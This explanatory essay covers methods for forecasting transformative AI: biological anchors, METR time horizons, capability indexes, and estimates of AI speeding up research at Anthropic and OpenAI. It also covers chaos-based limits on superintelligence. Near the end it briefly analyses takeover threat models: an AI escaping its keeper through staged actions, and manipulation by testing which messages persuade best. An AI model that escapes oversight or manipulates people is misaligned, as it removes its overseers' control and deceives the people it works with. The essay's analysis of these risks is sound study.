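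In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to date AI from the brain without assuming that anyone would understand it. Her method, called biological anchors, has roughly three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the brain does.
2. Use this and other biological quantities to estimate how much computation it would take to train a machine that could transform the economy.
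3. Estimate when someone will be able to afford that much, given trends in hardware prices, algorithms and spending.

One of her anchors is the computation a brain does while a person grows up, which is about 10²⁴ operations (10¹⁵ a second for about a billion seconds, or 32 years). Another is all the computation that nervous systems did during evolution, which she put at about 10⁴¹ operations. She spread her probability over these and several anchors in between, and got a median date of around 2050.

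The first step, estimating the brain's computation, is very uncertain. AI Impacts lists estimates from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ operations a second. The lowest is John von Neumann's from 1958, and the highest is for a model that follows the random motion of molecules. If affordable computing power grew tenfold every five years, it would take 160 years to go from the lowest estimate to the highest. Noise and chaos in the brain matter to the estimate only for someone who thinks a machine has to reproduce them.

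Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that it is unsound to forecast machine intelligence from the amount of computation the brain uses. He said brains and computers use computation so differently that we can infer very little about what one needs from what the other needs. A computer's requirement depends on which algorithms people have found, and nobody can determine that by studying the brain. He noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar calculation in 1988 and arrived at a date of about 2010.

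The record partly supports Yudkowsky. Training Chinchilla in 2022 took about 6 × 10²³ operations, by the standard rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is more than half of Cotra's figure for a human upbringing, yet Chinchilla was far less capable than an adult. Developers have since trained models with far more computing power. But Cotra had given that anchor little weight, and she was right to treat computing power as a main driver of progress. Her method at least gave her a date she could revise as evidence came in, and in 2022 she brought her median forward to about 2040.

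The Direct Approach, a later model from the research group Epoch AI, replaces the biological quantities with scaling laws for language models. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, its default settings give a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median arrival date of 2036. Those settings only extend past trends, and Epoch's staff don't present the result as their own forecast.

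### Why a trend needs no model of a mind

A forecaster can also measure what machines do and extend the trend. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares one such trend in AI with Moore's law. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling roughly every year. The doubling time later lengthened to about two years, but the growth continued for more than 50 years, even though nobody could have predicted which engineer would have the next good idea.

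A total can be predictable even when the individual steps behind it aren't. Suppose that in a typical year a hundred separate advances each add 0.15 points to an index of machine ability, give or take 0.15. If the advances are independent, the index will rise by 15 points, give or take only 1.5. The calculation doesn't model the researchers' brains or how the machines work.

Averaging does not help with events that affect all the advances at once, such as a chip shortage or a law that stops training. It also does not guarantee that next year's advances will be as large as this year's.

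### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can do. It times people on each task, mostly in software, and then fits a curve to each model's results. In its simplest form, the chance that a model succeeds at a task that takes people a time t is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, since the chance of success is one half when t equals h, and β measures how sharply success drops as tasks get longer. When β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean the model can reliably do a day's work unsupervised.

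Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these figures:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The time horizon METR measures doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every four months between o1 and GPT-5. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of its limit. METR's 95% range was 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress.

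The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For the AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the recent growth more impressive, because models spent nearly two years in the easier range and then moved faster through the harder one.

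In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are unrealistic. A computer can score every task automatically, no task involves working with others, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. The sampling problem may matter less for a forecast than it seems. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, the true horizons would be half as long, but they would double just as often and reach any given length only one doubling later. If the percentage error grew with task length, it would be more serious because it would change the doubling time.

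The second problem is harder to dismiss. In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update whose title describes abilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse where the work needed judgment. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

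Figures from inside a company show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

So the agents' 50% horizon on this work was probably below four hours in October, far less than METR had estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 eight months earlier. Even so, the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the task length at which they succeeded 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. However, staff may have changed which tasks they handed over, and success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

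In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data like these to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated both how long a task AI can handle and how fast that length is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would imply. His case is strong on the current task length but weaker on its growth, because the growth data cover only four months at one company.

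### Capability indexes and the speed of progress

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score, which avoids having to time people. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the leading score in August 2026 was 161 and rising by about 15 points a year. They noticed that the leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points, but a point has no meaning in itself, so a forecaster still has to guess which score would amount to human-level intelligence.

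Whether progress appears to have sped up depends on which company's own version of the index is used. OpenAI's rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, close to Epoch's long-run rate of 14, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The growth rate of Anthropic's rose from about 15 points a year to about 29 after October 2025, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese report on a METR study.

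For that study, METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed. Other assumptions about how hard the tests were gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, so the data are almost compatible with no speed-up. The index also mainly covers tasks that are easy to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

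A single jump can look like a steeper trend for a while. If one unusually good model adds 14 points to an index that otherwise rises 15 points a year, the index rises 29 points that year and 15 the next. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit this pattern, with Mythos as the jump, but he thinks the unreleased models that METR saw rule it out. Another year of scores would be better evidence of whether the trend has steepened.

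### How far current forecasts differ

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland and Kokotajlo, also uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version of its August model, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months, and the uplift at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI at 20. That takes

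$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

and gives a date in spring 2028. But if uplift were only 1.04, which he considered roughly the lowest plausible value, the same sum would take almost four years. A forecast of this kind doesn't depend on how complex the brain is, but it is very sensitive to a number that people have trouble measuring.

After METR's study, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they expect an AI that outperforms the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of as much acceleration from AI as they now infer. If METR is right, that is evidence against their old model, but such a surprising result is also a reason to check the measurement. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly,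 There’s No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

The forecasts are for different things, which accounts for part of the spread:

| Forecast | What arrives | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AGI, by a definition that includes some robotics | 25% by 2048 |
| Direct Approach, default settings | AI that transforms the economy | 50% by 2036 |
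| AI experts, spring 2026 | AGI, by the strict definition for desk work | About 40% by 2050 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

The first row comes from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which notes that those forecasters answered before ChatGPT appeared. Forecasters are also self-selected, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to spend time predicting it.

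Some of the experts' caution seems to come from being slow to update. In the spring survey, their median guess for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Mythos. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from 3.1 to 8 hours in under six months, yet the median expert expected 8 hours only by 2030.

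Forecasters can agree about the tests and still disagree by decades. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. They disagree about how much a high score shows about progress towards human-level ability. Erdil expects a long delay between passing the tests and doing people's jobs. The poor results on open-ended work support him, while the growth in OpenAI's figures for real tasks supports Lifland.

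People's unpredictability does affect these forecasts in one way. A few executives and politicians could decide to pause development, and the choices of so few people don't average out. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of reaching some milestone in 2027 without a pause and 5% with one. If she thinks a pause has a 30% chance, her overall probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 5% = 36.5%. The AI Futures Project avoids the problem by forecasting only what happens if nobody slows down, so its dates are earlier than they should be in a forecast that accounts for a possible slowdown.

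### How far above people machines could go

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue for a different kind of limit. They consider a superintelligence that has unlimited thinking power but must obey the laws of physics. It could play chess much better than any person, but it could play noughts and crosses no better than a careful child because the game is too easy. They think some other tasks, such as predicting a chaotic system, are so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly.

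Their example is pinball, and the fivefold growth in error at each bounce comes from simple geometry. Suppose a ball bounces between round disks with a radius R of 2 centimetres, set L = 5 centimetres apart. If the ball's path is off by a small distance d, it hits the curved edge at an angle that is off by at least d/R. The bounce doubles the error in direction, and by the time the ball reaches the next disk it is off by at least

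$$\frac{2L}{R}\,d = 5d$$

Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from measuring the ball's position and speed much more precisely than the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres. After 12 bounces, an error that small grows to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 centimetres, which is more than the radius of a disk. As with the logistic map, measuring more precisely extends the prediction by only a few steps.

This argument is sound for predictions from a single measurement, but it doesn't limit a player who can keep measuring and correcting. If she can measure the ball to a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce, and nudge it just as precisely, the error never grows beyond half a millimetre and she can continue indefinitely. Engineers control the hot, turbulent gas in experimental fusion reactors this way, with systems that react quickly but aren't especially sophisticated. AI Impacts makes the same point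 about weather: people can influence it by seeding clouds, but they would have to adjust their plan every day. Machines react faster than people, and fast reactions can make up for poor foresight.

A planner can also choose a course that doesn't depend on what she can't predict. Someone building a house near the coast doesn't know when the next hurricane will come, but she can build further inland. If chaos alone made skilful planning impossible, people couldn't plan either. To show that machines can't go far beyond people, Heninger and Johnson would need to show that people have already found most of the world's useful regularities, which the mathematics of chaos doesn't imply.

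The argument from unpredictability works best against stories in which an AI says one odd sentence to its keeper and sets off a long chain of events that ends in its escape. Each event depends on details that chaos would soon make unpredictable, so nobody could plan the whole chain in advance. But an AI that could act again at each stage wouldn't need to plan that far ahead.

Heninger and Johnson also suggest that people may be harder to manipulate than some writers fear. A machine can't rehearse a conversation on an exact copy of someone if the copy's brain activity diverges from the original's within a second. But manipulators rarely need an exact copy. If one version of a message persuades 12% of readers and another persuades 9%, the sender can pick the better one without knowing how any particular reader will respond. AI Impacts suggests studying the most effective brainwashing people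 have managed, to get some idea of how much a skilled manipulator can achieve, but it hadn't yet done so.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman reach a more hopeful conclusion from a similar premise. They think intelligence matters less for long-term goals, where everyone has to rely on rules of thumb, so people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts reports that they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts isn't convinced, because leaders may also need other qualities, such as charisma, and finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult.

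Small advantages in prediction can also add up. Suppose a machine trades in a market so close to random that it is right only 51% of the time, and it wins or loses the same amount on each trade. After one trade, it is barely more likely to be ahead than someone guessing. After 10,000 independent trades, it has about a 98% chance of being ahead, although it still can't reliably predict the next one.
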